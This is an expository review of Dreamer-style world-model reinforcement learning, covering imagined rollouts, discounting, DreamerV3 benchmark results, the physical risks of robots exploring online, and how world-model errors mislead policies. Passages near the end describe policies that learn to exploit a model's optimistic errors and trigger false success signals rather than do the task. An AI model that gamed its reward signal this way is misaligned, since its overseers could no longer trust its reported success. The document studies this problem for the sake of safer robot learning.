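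DreamerV2 could train its actor with gradients through the dynamics, with Reinforce, or with a mixture of the two. Hafner and colleagues found that gradients through the dynamics worked substantially better for continuous control, and Reinforce worked substantially better on Atari. Compared with a mixture, using only gradients through the dynamics lowered the score on 44 of 55 Atari games and raised it on 5, while using only Reinforce lowered it on 24 and raised it on 18. DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for both discrete and continuous actions, which fits its aim of using a single configuration across tasks.

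Long rollouts can also make the update explode or vanish. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the gradient contains a product with one factor for every imagined step. Over fifteen steps, factors of 1.3 multiply to about 51, and factors of 0.7 to about 0.005.

This does not always happen, and robotics work has returned to the approach. *SuperMimic* (2026), a controller for humanoid robots, differentiates through 32 imagined steps and adds a critic at the end. The stated reason is that over short horizons this gradient has much lower variance than Reinforce-type estimates. Its world model trains on its own multi-step predictions, which keeps long rollouts stable. In *Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model* (2026), at most 0.25 per cent of rollouts reached the gradient-size limit, even at 24 steps.

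The literature describes Reinforce as unbiased, meaning that its estimate is correct on average for returns *in imagination*, which may differ from returns in the real environment. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, 2026) shows that random errors in the predicted rewards do little harm if they average to zero, because the estimate stays unbiased and the added variance shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. However, more rollouts do not correct the error when the reward predictor is consistently wrong about one kind of situation.

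### What "long-horizon" means

Dreamer imagines only a short way into the future, although papers on it say that it learns long-horizon behaviour. An imagined rollout in DreamerV3 has 16 states, the starting state and 15 predicted ones. Minecraft runs at 20 steps per second, so the rollout covers less than a second of play.

The critic estimates the rewards that lie beyond the end of a rollout. Suppose a robot is rewarded for reaching a mark 60 steps away. Imagined rollouts from its present position are too short to reach the mark, but those that start ten steps from it can, so the critic learns to give high values to that area. Rollouts that end in that area then have high lambda-returns, and the critic raises its values for the places where they began. Over many updates, the high values spread back to the robot's present position.

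Hafner and colleagues tested how much the critic contributes by training a version of DreamerV1 without one. This version was shortsighted and succeeded only on tasks that need only quick reactions, such as walking. With rollouts of 20 steps, the full agent beat both this version and the planning agent PlaNet on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other four. Its results also depended much less on rollout length.

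The discount factor γ limits how much distant rewards contribute to the critic's value estimates. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, so the weight on a reward falls gradually, to 0.96 after 15 steps, 0.37 after 333 and 0.05 after 1,000. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), or about 333, which is the same total as counting the next 333 steps in full and ignoring everything afterwards.

In Minecraft, 333 steps are about 17 seconds. An experienced player needs some 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to find a diamond, and a reward that far away has a weight of around 10⁻³¹. The reward for the diamond therefore has practically no influence on what the agent does at the beginning, and the rewards for the eleven earlier milestones have to lead it there. For safety, this means that a harm that appears 15 steps after its cause can show up directly in a rollout, while one that appears a few hundred steps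 later can influence the actor only through the critic, and one that appears several thousand steps later has practically no influence.

Longer rollouts let the agent look further ahead, but each predicted step builds on the errors of the previous ones, and recent experiments disagree on the best length. In a driving simulator, *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) obtained its best return with rollouts of 5 steps, and longer ones led to overestimated values. The muscle-driven controller did best with 16 steps, which is a third of a second on that machine. With 8 steps one training run stalled, and 24 steps took more computing time without improving the result. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), which trains robot policies that take language instructions, the longest rollouts tested gave the best policies. The reward there was a single success signal,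 and shorter rollouts may have done worse because they seldom reached it. The best length seems to depend on the model's accuracy and on how soon rewards arrive, so DreamerV3's 15 steps are only a reasonable default.

### What DreamerV3 achieved

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains with one set of hyperparameters, the settings that designers usually tune for each task. It outperformed PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, in every domain. The comparison with specialized agents was closer:

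| Benchmark | Tasks | Real experience per task | Result against specialized agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 games | 200 million frames | Better than MuZero, with much less computation |
| ProcGen | 16 games with random levels | 50 million frames | Better than the best tuned agents |
| DMLab | 30 tasks in 3D mazes and rooms | 100 million frames | Better than agents with ten times the data |
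| Atari100k | 26 games | 400,000 frames | Best apart from EfficientZero, which resets levels early |
| Control from sensor readings | 20 tasks | 1 million steps | Level with the best, including TD-MPC2 |
| Control from images | 20 tasks | 1 million steps | Better than the best, including TD-MPC2 |

The two remaining domains are Minecraft and a collection of small diagnostic tasks. DreamerV3 also set a new best score on the diagnostic tasks. The single configuration did not include the amount of training per real step, which Hafner and colleagues fitted to each benchmark's data budget. It ranged from 32 replayed steps for each new one on Atari to 1,024 on the diagnostic tasks. Someone with a new robot would still have to choose this number.

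In Minecraft, the agent starts with nothing and has to find a diamond in a randomly generated world. Earlier systems had needed recordings of human play or a designed sequence of lessons. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and none of the agents trained with three other algorithms did. But DreamerV3 was still unreliable at the end of training, when it obtained a diamond in 0.4 per cent of episodes.

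The game was also somewhat easier than the one people play. Breaking a block normally means holding a button for hundreds of steps, and Hafner and colleagues calculate that a random policy has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ of breaking a block of wood this way. They therefore made blocks break faster.

Scientific American (2025) reports that Dreamer needs around nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert. The nine days are the running time on one graphics processor, with 64 copies of the game running in parallel. Hafner and colleagues put the agent's experience at about 100 days of game time. On a physical machine, each of the agent's 100 million steps in the game would be a real movement.

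### A vision-language model that learns in its own latent states

DreamerV3 starts each task with untrained networks. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same loop to a model that already has general knowledge. Its system, DWELL, takes a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model pretrained on images and text, freezes it, and adds two small sets of trainable weights. One set turns the model into a world model that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The other turns it into a policy that acts on those latent states. The policy trains with PPO on imagined rollouts of 3 to 15 steps, using lambda-returns and a critic.

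Li and colleagues compared DWELL with other ways of training the same vision-language model on five simulated environments, with the same amount of real interaction. The numbers are success rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | Overall | Sokoban (pushing boxes) | FrozenLake (crossing ice with holes) | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
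| PPO, model-free | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| GRPO, model-free | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| LeWorldModel, another latent world model | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| DWELL | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Imagination helped most in the two puzzles, where a wrong push or step can't be undone. In navigation, GRPO performed far better. Li and colleagues suggest that predicting the future adds little there because the current camera image already shows what to do. DWELL needed 38 to 58 per cent fewer GPU-hours than AdaWorld, a world model that generates images of the future.

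A success rate of 0.38 is low in absolute terms, and all the environments are simulations. DWELL's predictions are also deterministic, so the policy can't distinguish a confident prediction from a guess. Falling through the ice, like falling down the stairs in the worked example, ends the imagined episode without a penalty, so the agent loses only the reward for reaching the goal.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues stopped updating the world model after its initial training but kept training the policy inside it. At first this made little difference. Later, the policy with the frozen model stopped improving on both puzzles, while the one whose model kept receiving new real experience continued to improve. They attribute this to the changing policy reaching situations that the original data did not cover.

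## What can go wrong when the agent collects its own data

A Dreamer agent repeatedly returns to the real environment to collect data while its policy is still being trained, and it can do real damage there.

### Where the danger comes from

Early policies are close to random because the networks have trained on very little data. A robot that needs an hour to learn to walk moves badly for most of that hour, and its motors can apply their full strength from the first minute.

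The robot's actions remain somewhat random even after it has become skilled, partly because of the entropy bonus. Hafner and colleagues' agent samples each real action from the actor's probabilities, so its motor commands can jump back and forth from one step to the next.

*HumanoidNDM* (2026), a study of fine-tuning humanoid robots on real data, measured the physical effects of such jumps on a Unitree G1 robot raising its arms sideways. Adding random noise to every action made joint jitter about 17 times as high as without noise (1.275 against 0.076 on the study's scale) and made the body shake about 16 times as much. These ratios don't carry over directly to Dreamer, because its actor usually becomes less random as it learns. When the researchers instead made slow, smooth changes to the movement the robot was meant to follow, jitter rose only to 0.099, so a robot can explore with little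 extra shaking.

The standard objective has no term for harm, and a cost predictor that learns from the robot's own experience needs examples of accidents. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) note that an agent still has to make a mistake several times before it learns not to repeat it. Such repetition is tolerable when the mistake scuffs a wall, but not when it injures someone.

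The examples can also come from a simulator. *Simulation Distillation* (2026) inserted bad actions into simulated runs so that its world model trained on mistakes, recoveries and failed attempts before it was used on a real robot. This works to the extent that simulated accidents resemble real ones.

Some exploration methods add to the risk by sending the robot to situations that its model predicts poorly. The team behind *PlayWorld* (2026), which trains video world models for robots, considered this ideal in theory but hard to run reliably. The model kept changing as new data came in, so the exploration signal drifted, which made the robot harder to monitor for safety. The team settled for varied behaviour close to what the robot's existing policy would do anyway. (Methods that explore with safety guarantees are a separate line of work.)

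A well-trained policy can also become unreliable again without any change to its weights. If the floor gets wet or the light changes, the agent has little relevant data, much as it did at the start of training, but it may now be moving far faster.

### DayDreamer: learning on four real robots

*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022), the main physical test of Dreamer, trained four robots from scratch in the real world, with no simulator or demonstrations. It used DreamerV2 with the same hyperparameters on all four. The main change was to run learning and data collection in parallel, so that a robot did not have to stop while its networks trained.

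| Robot | Task | Actions per second | Training time | Real steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree A1, four-legged | Roll over, stand up, walk | 20 | 1 hour | 72,000 | Walks at the target speed |
| UR5 arm | Move balls between two bins | 2 | 8 hours | 57,600 | 2.5 objects a minute |
| XArm, a cheaper arm | Move a soft object between two bins | about 0.5 | 10 hours | 18,000 | 3.1 objects a minute |
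| Sphero Ollie, wheeled | Drive to a fixed spot | 2 | 2 hours | 14,400 | Average distance from the goal 0.15 of the area's size |

The step counts follow from the action rates and the training times, and ignore pauses.

The quadruped started on its back. It rolled onto its feet within 5 minutes and learned to stand about 20 minutes later. After about an hour it was walking with a pronking gait, hopping with all four feet leaving the ground together. The researchers then knocked it over repeatedly with a large pole. Within another 10 minutes, it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm, learned only to roll over in the same time. The published curve shows a single training run, so there is little evidence of how much the one-hour training time would vary between runs.

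The UR5 and XArm robot arms both worked from camera images and received a reward only when they grasped or released something. With Dreamer, the UR5 made little progress for two hours, then improved until it was nearly as fast as people controlling the same arm with a joystick. Two model-free agents, Rainbow and PPO, learned to pick up a ball and drop it straight back into the same bin. The XArm with Dreamer became about as fast as a person. On the wheeled robot, the model-free algorithm DrQv2 did as well as Dreamer.

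The quadruped's reward gave it only partial protection from damage. The robot could earn up to 14 points per step: one for being upright, three for holding its hips, shoulders and knees in a standing pose, and ten for walking forward. Each term counted only if the earlier ones were at least 0.7, so a robot on its back earned almost nothing until it got up, which discouraged falling. But the reward didn't depend on how hard the robot landed, how much its motors strained or what its legs hit. The UR5's reward likewise covered only grasping and releasing, so knocking the arm against the side of a bin didn't by itself lower the reward.

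Slow damage could hardly have affected the robots' behaviour even if the reward had included it. Wu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, which gives all future steps the same total weight as 20 undiscounted steps, or one second for the quadruped. A harm that appeared five seconds after its cause would count about 0.6 per cent as much as an immediate one, and wear builds up over hours.

### Precautions and troubles

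Wu and colleagues protected the robots in several ways that did not depend on what the agent had learned:

- A Butterworth filter, which removes rapid fluctuations from a signal, smoothed the commands to the quadruped's motors.
- The quadruped wore a protective shell. The paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements, which thank two colleagues for help with printing it.
- The UR5 could move only within and above the bins. It could move up and down only while holding an object, and its gripper opened automatically above the correct bin.

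People also stepped in. The training area was small, so the researchers moved the quadruped by hand whenever it reached the edge, leaving its joints and orientation as they were. They describe the training as being "without resets", which is fair in the sense that nobody set the robot back on its feet. But the robot couldn't have trained alone in that room. (The researchers also had to free the robot's legs from a locked position, but this happened while SAC was in control.)

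After each 100-step episode, a series of random high-power motor commands moved the wheeled robot to a new starting position. This would have happened up to about 140 times in two hours. It is an easy way to reset a small toy robot, but with a heavy vehicle it would probably be the most dangerous part of the experiment.

The quadruped fell during training. Wu and colleagues mark the falls on the learning curve but give no total. They also warn that many hours of learning wear out a robot, which may then need human help or repair. They don't list any repairs, so the rate of damage in this experiment is unknown.

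The XArm stood near large windows, so the team trained it after sundown to keep the lighting constant. When the sun rose, strong sunlight fell across the scene and the arm's performance collapsed. The agent kept learning, recovered in about five hours, or about 9,000 actions at its usual rate, and then exceeded its earlier performance.

During the collapse, the arm moved fewer objects, and Wu and colleagues report no damage. A similar loss of skill in a delivery robot or a car could mean five hours of unreliable driving. The recovery is good evidence that Dreamer can adapt, but it depended on a setting where the arm could safely fail for that long.

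The experiment as a whole shows that Dreamer can learn quickly on a physical robot when people have arranged the surroundings so that most mistakes are harmless. It was not designed to test whether the agent would become careful by itself.

### Fifty-eight days in which dying is free

DreamerV3's Minecraft agents had a much larger budget for mistakes. At 20 steps per second, each agent's 100 million steps come to about 58 days of continuous play, day and night:

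100,000,000 ÷ 20 = 5,000,000 seconds ≈ 58 days

Hafner and colleagues' figure of about 100 days doesn't match the speed they state. A laboratory would need 64 robots to match the 64 parallel copies of the game.

Each agent would have begun nearly 2,800 episodes even if the player had never died early. After a death, the game generated a new world, and the only direct penalty was a small one for lost health. A player has ten hearts, and losing all of them subtracted 0.1 points, a tenth of the reward for picking up a log. The agent also gained 0.01 points for each heart that healed, so an injury followed by a full recovery had almost no effect on its total reward.

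Dreamer can need 58 days of experience when a task is long and rewards are rare, but not every robot will need that much. The quadruped in *DayDreamer* needed 72,000 steps, about 1,400 times fewer.

*ROBEL* (2019), a benchmark built on low-cost robots, gives a rough idea of how much damage so much movement would do to hardware. At one site, 19 motors broke over 9,000 hours of training, and at another, 10 broke over 5,000 hours, which is about one per 500 hours at each site. At that rate, 58 days of continuous movement would break about three motors. The number could be quite different for another machine, and the *ROBEL* counts include the period when the robots were still in development. The counts also cover only damage to the robot itself.

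### Later experiments on real robots

The recent study closest to *DayDreamer* is by Domberg and Schildbach (2026), who let DreamerV3 retrain itself on a one-tenth-scale model car. The reward increased with the car's forward speed, with a penalty for hitting the edge of the track. The agent first trained for 10 million steps in a simulator. While driving, it continuously compared the world model's predictions with what happened. If the error in the predicted observations or rewards moved more than three standard deviations from its usual level, training started again.

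On the real track, the car drove more jerkily than in the simulator, often came too close to the walls, and crashed. The prediction error rose at once and training restarted. After about 10,000 steps, or 8 minutes, the driving was steadier. The reward returned to its simulator level after about 40,000 steps. Domberg and Schildbach don't say how many times the car crashed.

They then put socks on the rear wheels to reduce grip. The car slipped and sometimes spun out of control in corners, and the reward fell by about 20 per cent. The agent eventually learned to drive a little more slowly. More worryingly, the average error in the predicted observations hardly changed. The model clearly mispredicted how fast the car was turning, but averaging over all the measurements hid this. An alarm based on that average alone could have missed a spinning car. The method also tracked errors in the predicted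 reward, partly because observation errors don't show how a change affects performance.

Retraining can also fail. In a simulated test, the researchers slowed the motors in one hind leg of a quadruped. In one run, the measurements never settled, and the system ended the attempt to adapt. A real robot would have kept stumbling until the system stopped it.

Other teams limit what the real robot does during learning. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning*, fine-tuned a Booster T1 humanoid on 80 to 590 seconds of real data. Like Dreamer, their method trains a policy inside a world model. On the real robot, the policy always took its average action, with no added randomness, and it tried varied actions only in the model. The robot's posture became more upright and its walk smoother.

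Operators still had to watch the robot and stop it remotely if it did something unsafe, such as drifting towards an obstacle. An episode also ended automatically when certain physical quantities passed fixed limits. The robot then switched to a mode that damped its movements. The whole process took several hours and frequent battery changes, and produced less than ten minutes of data.

Huang and colleagues also found that removing randomness from the real robot's actions can disrupt learning. In simulation, three model-free algorithms became unstable or got steadily worse when they learned only from such data. Exploration inside the model solved the problem, but only when the model had the laws of rigid-body motion built in. With ordinary neural networks, the policy tried actions absent from the training data, the predictions became physically impossible, and learning failed. Dreamer's world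 model has no built-in physics either, so it isn't clear that Dreamer could move all its exploration into imagination in the same way.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Task-Invariant Properties via Dreamer*, went further and froze the policy after training their Dreamer-based quadruped system in simulation. They then used a few real runs to correct only the world model. This could still improve the robot's behaviour because the policy takes the model's memory as an input. The robot climbed a 53-centimetre obstacle in every trial, while the comparison method succeeded in 10 per cent of trials.

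*Robotic World Model* (2025) avoided learning on hardware entirely. Its agent, which is not Dreamer, learned online in a simulation of a single robot, meant to imitate the limits of real training. The agent failed more than 20 times on average during this stage, often because the policy had exploited small errors in the model and collided with something. According to the paper, this many failures would be harmful on a real robot, and getting a large robot back up after each one would also be a practical problem.

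### Documented and argued harm

The evidence is uneven, and it is strongest for the milder kinds of harm.

| Harm | What researchers report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Wu and colleagues mark them on the quadruped's learning curve | A total, and any damage they caused |
| Crashes | Domberg and Schildbach describe a model car that hit the track's walls | A count |
| Wear | Wu and colleagues name it as a limitation; *ROBEL* counts 29 broken motors | A rate for Dreamer agents |
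| Injury to people | No case in either of the two Dreamer studies | Any direct test |

Falls do not always cause damage. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024), which introduced a light two-legged robot, recorded 38 falls, some of them on concrete. The only damage was two failures from loose screws and glue, and the robot was usually ready to continue within 3 to 5 seconds. A good design can limit the damage many mistakes do to the robot, but it does less to protect a person standing where the robot falls.

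Robots can also wear out when they run policies trained entirely in simulation. The robot hand in *DeXtreme* (2022) ran such policies, and although it moved gently, its cables broke or burned and needed regular replacement. To measure how much wear online learning adds, researchers would have to compare wear during learning with wear during ordinary use, which neither Dreamer study does.

The concern about injury is based on how the algorithm works. Dreamer samples its actions in the same way whether the arm weighs one kilogram or a hundred, and without a cost signal, a collision with a person need not affect the objective. This reasoning seems sound. The lack of reported injuries is only weak evidence against it, because the robots were small and worked in restricted spaces.

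### The case for fresh data

One good reason to collect data online despite these risks is that new data corrects the model. In Li and colleagues' puzzles, a policy whose world model stopped receiving real experience eventually stopped improving. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) deliberately searched for its model's errors, both by exploring the model through a virtual-reality headset and by training policies to find them. It then collected real data where the model was wrong and trained the model again. This took seven rounds for a humanoid that had to pick up a box.

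Fresh data also avoids the errors of simulators. After 10 million simulated steps, Domberg and Schildbach's car still crashed on a real track. Huang and colleagues' humanoid policy worked in two simulators but failed on the robot. Some things are hard to simulate, such as the soft object on a string that the XArm had to move. Dreamer learned directly from the real object, and even learned to use the string to pull it out of a corner.

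The third benefit is adaptation to unplanned conditions. *HumanoidNDM* tested one robot with a damaged arm motor and another carrying a bucket of water, and fine-tuning on real data improved the performance of both. In one test, the robot had to balance on one leg with extra weights on its calves. The original policy couldn't keep the other leg up at all. A policy trained in a simulator that included the weights kept it up for 0.4 seconds, and one fine-tuned on 200 real attempts kept it up for 1.9 seconds. These are averages of only three trials, but the advantage over the simulator-trained policy is large.

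All this supports collecting new data from the real environment, but it is weaker support for letting a partly trained policy collect that data. In the box-lifting project, human operators could reproduce the robot's high-level actions, so they could collect the missing data themselves. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), a Dreamer-type model learned from six hours of recordings in which people controlled a robot arm. The policy trained on trajectories imagined by the model and controlled the real arm only during evaluation.

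The agent's own data has one advantage: it covers the situations that the agent's current policy gets into. People control a robot differently and may never make the policy's mistakes, so experiments are needed to find out how far recordings of people can replace the agent's own experience.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep improving after deployment, ranks three ways for a robot to learn by physical risk. Learning directly on the hardware, with limits on how much the policy may change, is the riskiest. Learning on the hardware while a human or another robot protects it comes next, and learning inside a reconstruction of the robot's surroundings is the least risky. The risk falls as the real robot has less to do, but the result then depends more on a learned model.

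### Cost during training and cost afterwards

A dangerous training run can produce a safe final policy, so the final policy's behavior doesn't show how many failures occurred during training. The agent in *Robotic World Model* failed more than 20 times on average while learning in simulation, yet the resulting policy walked reliably on two real robots.

The two costs also grow in different ways. If training causes C collisions and the finished policy causes c per hour, then N robots that each run for H hours cause a total of

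C + c × H × N

Suppose agent A collides 200 times in training and then once every 100 hours, while agent B collides 5 times in training and then 5 times every 100 hours. A's total falls below B's only after 4,875 hours if one robot runs the finished policy, but after about 49 hours if 100 robots run it at once. If the collisions only scuff walls, a company with a large fleet should choose A.

This reasoning fails when the collisions injure people. Nobody would accept 200 injuries in a laboratory to prevent more injuries later. Training therefore needs a separate limit on serious harm, however good the final policy turns out to be.

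Such a limit is hard to check from published results. Wu et al. and Domberg and Schildbach both plot reward throughout training, but neither paper gives the total number of falls or crashes. Reporting the number of unsafe events and human interventions, alongside the hours of training, would take little effort and would let others compare methods.

An agent that never stops learning has no final policy to evaluate separately. The XArm had already learned its task when the sun rose, and the model car had adapted to its track when it was fitted with socks. Both then had to learn again while they worked. Domberg and Schildbach suggest that when to stop learning depends on the setting. An inspection robot with a broken joint in a factory should perhaps learn just enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, because more experiments could damage the equipment around it. A rover stuck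 on another planet can't wait for a mechanic, so it has to keep trying even at the risk of further damage.

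## When imagined futures are wrong

Practising in imagination lets an agent make many of its mistakes outside the real environment, but the policy then learns from the model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that the path past a vase is clear, the policy can learn to take that path and break the vase. An imagined rollout without accidents is therefore evidence of safety only if the model would have predicted an accident when the same actions would cause one in the real environment.

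### From missing data to a broken vase

Wang and colleagues trace how an error travels through six stages: data, state, imagined dynamics, evaluation, action and feedback. In the robot's room, a failure might go like this:

1. The replay buffer contains few recordings in which a chair hides the vase.
2. The latent state loses the vase's position once the vase is out of sight.
3. Imagined rollouts show a clear floor behind the chair.
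4. The critic gives the direct route a high value, and the actor learns to take it.
5. The real robot drives fast, and its brakes respond too late to avoid the vase.
6. The collision enters the replay buffer and changes the next version of the model.

Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, which here is the data. If the buffer had contained plenty of such recordings and the encoder had still omitted the vase from the state, they would attribute the failure to the state, and more recordings of the same kind might not help. If the model had predicted the collision but the designer had left vases out of the cost function, better predictions wouldn't help either. You can't tell from a collision alone which of these happened. Wang and colleagues found few studies that trace an error from the model to a real consequence.

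Many errors have no consequences. The survey calls an error *decision-critical* if it changes a choice that matters for safety, such as which of two routes looks safer. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, show how rare such errors can be. They used an ordinary simulator of the video game Pong as the "model" and a version whose screen sometimes went black as "reality". The same policy scored 21 points in the first and 15 in the second. Only two of the 15 blackouts caused the loss, and one of them came 64 steps before the point it led the policy to lose. A model's average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether its policies are safe.

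### Errors that build up over a rollout

In imagination, each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction, so errors can accumulate. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound on the effect. In the simplest case, each step adds an error of at most ε to the latent state, and earlier errors neither grow nor shrink. After k steps the state is off by at most kε. If the reward predictor's error is at most L times the error in the state, plus an error ε_R of its own, then over H steps

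error in the return ≲ L · ε · H²/2 + ε_R · H

Doubling the length of the rollout roughly quadruples the first term. This is a worst case, because real errors can also cancel out.

Li and colleagues measured the actual growth for DIAMOND, a diffusion world model, again on Pong. Over 48 runs, it overpredicted the score by 0.6 points on average after 100 steps and by 23.9 after 2,000, which is enough to turn a 21-point win into a loss. Twenty times as many steps gave about forty times the error. That is more than proportional, but far below the 400-fold increase that a quadratic law would give. (The ratio is rough, because the gap at 100 steps varied a lot between runs.)

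A hypothetical calculation shows what length does to safety. Suppose the model has a 1 per cent chance of missing a hazard at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15 per cent over 16 steps

1 − 0.99³³³ ≈ 96 per cent over 333 steps

A DreamerV3 rollout has 16 states, but the agent's discount factor makes it look ahead roughly 333 steps. Short rollouts limit the build-up of model errors but don't remove the problem, because the critic must estimate the value beyond the rollout and learns largely from the same model.

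In practice, errors are correlated. A model that has lost the vase from its latent state at one step will probably still lack it at the next. Errors also cluster in situations with little data. In an extreme case with the same 1 per cent average, the model might miss the vase at every step in one room out of a hundred, and never in the others. The chance of a faulty rollout is then only 1 per cent, whatever its length. But every rollout in that room is wrong in the same way, so no amount of imagined practice there will reveal the vase.

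Errors build up partly because of how these models are trained. DreamerV3 trains its dynamics predictor only on memories updated with real images, not on the predictor's own output. *Robotic World Model* trains a model on the model's own predictions, eight steps ahead, and this greatly reduced errors over long rollouts. An RSSM trained the same way was about as accurate as the paper's own network.

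For safety, the more important gap is the one between imagined and real *cost*. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, measured it for a Dreamer-like system in which several agents learn together and the world model includes a cost predictor. They first prove that the gap splits exactly into two parts:

real cost − imagined cost = Σ γᵗ (B_c(t) + γ B_V(t))

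B_c is how much the cost predictor underestimates the cost of the current step. B_V is how much the model underestimates future costs because it mispredicts the next state. Both are averages over the states the real system visits.

The model predicted too little cost in 17 of 18 training runs, and the exception had almost no real cost. In a simulated battle between two groups of eight soldiers, where each lost ally counts as cost, the average cost over a 14-step window was 0.73 in imagination and 1.08 in the game, so the model missed about a third of the losses. The cost predictor contributed little to this gap, since its own bias was under 1 per cent of the real cost. The measured error in B_V had the same sign as the gap, which suggests that the model could detect losses when they occurred but did not predict the situations that led to them. On a simulated running robot, the shortfall was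 35 per cent, but it ranged from 4 to 68 per cent across three runs.

Shmueli and Shperberg derive how far below the limit a policy's imagined cost must be to guarantee that the policy is safe, but find that this margin is too large to use in practice. It depends on how far the predicted probabilities of the next state can differ from the true ones. If that difference may exceed 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, the required margin is larger than any gap that could occur. The best upper estimates of the difference from their training data were around 0.7.

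### Policies that find the optimistic errors

Training makes actions more likely when the model predicts good results, even if the prediction is good only because it is wrong. The policy therefore tends to favour actions that the model overrates, a problem called *model exploitation*. Suppose that all 100 possible routes across a room hit something, and that the model has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly showing any given route as clear. If the errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one route looks clear. A policy that picks the best-looking route will then choose one that the model is wrong about, even though the model is wrong about only 1 per cent of routes on average.

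*Robotic World Model* reports that early in training, the predicted rewards rose above the rewards the policy actually earned in the simulator. The gap narrowed as training went on and the model received new data.

Many recent robot models also overpredict success before any policy exploits them, probably because they learn mainly from recordings of successful work. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for such models, the instruction described a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a video of the robot lifting it cleanly. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the world model LeWM predicted success for 21 of 23 failed attempts to move a cube. In one attempt, the robot dropped the cube, but the model's prediction showed the robot picking it up again.

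This optimism is greatest for bad policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted and actual success rates for four robot policies on three two-armed tasks. The line fitted to the baseline models' predictions implies that they would give a policy that never succeeds a success rate of about 9 per cent, but would be about right for one that always succeeds. *GroundedDream* (2026) likewise found that two existing world models overestimated success most for the weaker versions of a policy, which made the differences between good and bad versions look smaller. An agent that learns from such predictions gets little signal that a clumsy grasp is worse than a careful one.

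The problem gets worse when the policy learns to exploit the world model's errors. *WoVR* (2026), which trains language-guided robot policies in a world model, describes rollouts in which accumulated errors produce a false success signal. A policy trained on that signal learns to trigger it instead of doing the task. To reduce this, *WoVR* starts rollouts close to the decisive moments, so that fewer errors build up before them. Dreamer gets some of the same benefit by starting its rollouts from recorded situations.

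Some agents don't noticeably exploit their model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026), a paper on a planning method, compared predicted and actual returns over 30 test episodes of a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright, and found only small differences. The paper credits the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step. Dreamer also has a short horizon, but its actor doesn't replan. The pendulum is an easy case too, because its physics are simple and nothing is hidden from the agent.

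Errors in a world model can greatly reduce a policy's success on a real robot. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) compared a policy trained in an existing world model with one trained in a version repaired to better distinguish the consequences of different actions. Each policy made 200 attempts on a real robot, and the operator didn't know which one was running. The repair raised the success rate from 46.0 to 76.5 per cent. The experiment measured completed tasks, not accidents.

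Designers can discourage the policy from exploiting the world model's errors in several ways, such as penalising uncertainty in offline training, estimating cost pessimistically, and keeping the policy close to recorded behaviour, as Dreamer 4 does.

### Hazards missing from the latent state

The model can also go wrong before it predicts anything, if its latent state doesn't contain the hazard. Training on reconstruction and reward does little to make the model encode a small hazard, such as a thin cable on the floor. Wang and colleagues stress that a detail can be irrelevant to reward and still matter for cost, so a model that discards "distractions" to improve its score may discard a hazard too. Shmueli and Shperberg point out that without a cost predictor, nothing in the training of Dreamer-type models specifically encourages the latent state to represent cost. A critic added later would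 have to estimate danger from a state that may lack the relevant information.

Adding a label for danger doesn't always solve this. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies a robot that gets its own position and speed from motion sensors but can detect a block in its way only through the camera. The paper compares three latent states: one from an existing world model trained for planning, one from the same model with an extra network that learns to predict safety labels, and a separate one used only for safety. The researchers divided each latent state into cells and checked whether safe and dangerous movements ended up in the same cell, where a safety check can't tell them apart.

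Almost every safe movement shared a cell with a dangerous one in the first two latent states, but fewer than half did in the separate safety state. So the extra labels alone did little to separate safe movements from dangerous ones, perhaps because the original training objectives still determined most of what the state contained.

In the same study, a safety check that couldn't detect the block still met its required error rate over all hazards because it caught enough of the others. But it missed a much larger share of the hazards that the block caused. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would approve a robot that can barely detect one kind of obstacle.

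### Hazards that the sensors don't show

Sometimes the hazard is missing from the observation itself, so the encoder can't be the source of the error. A camera can't see through a chair, and a hot plate may look the same as a cold one in an ordinary image.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) tested the second case with a simulated vehicle that overheats if it stays in a hot region. A safety policy trained with an ordinary camera stopped inside the region, because the latent state didn't represent heat properly and staying there looked safe. Many people would choose stopping as the cautious default, but here it was dangerous. A policy trained with both an ordinary and an infrared camera accelerated out before the vehicle overheated.

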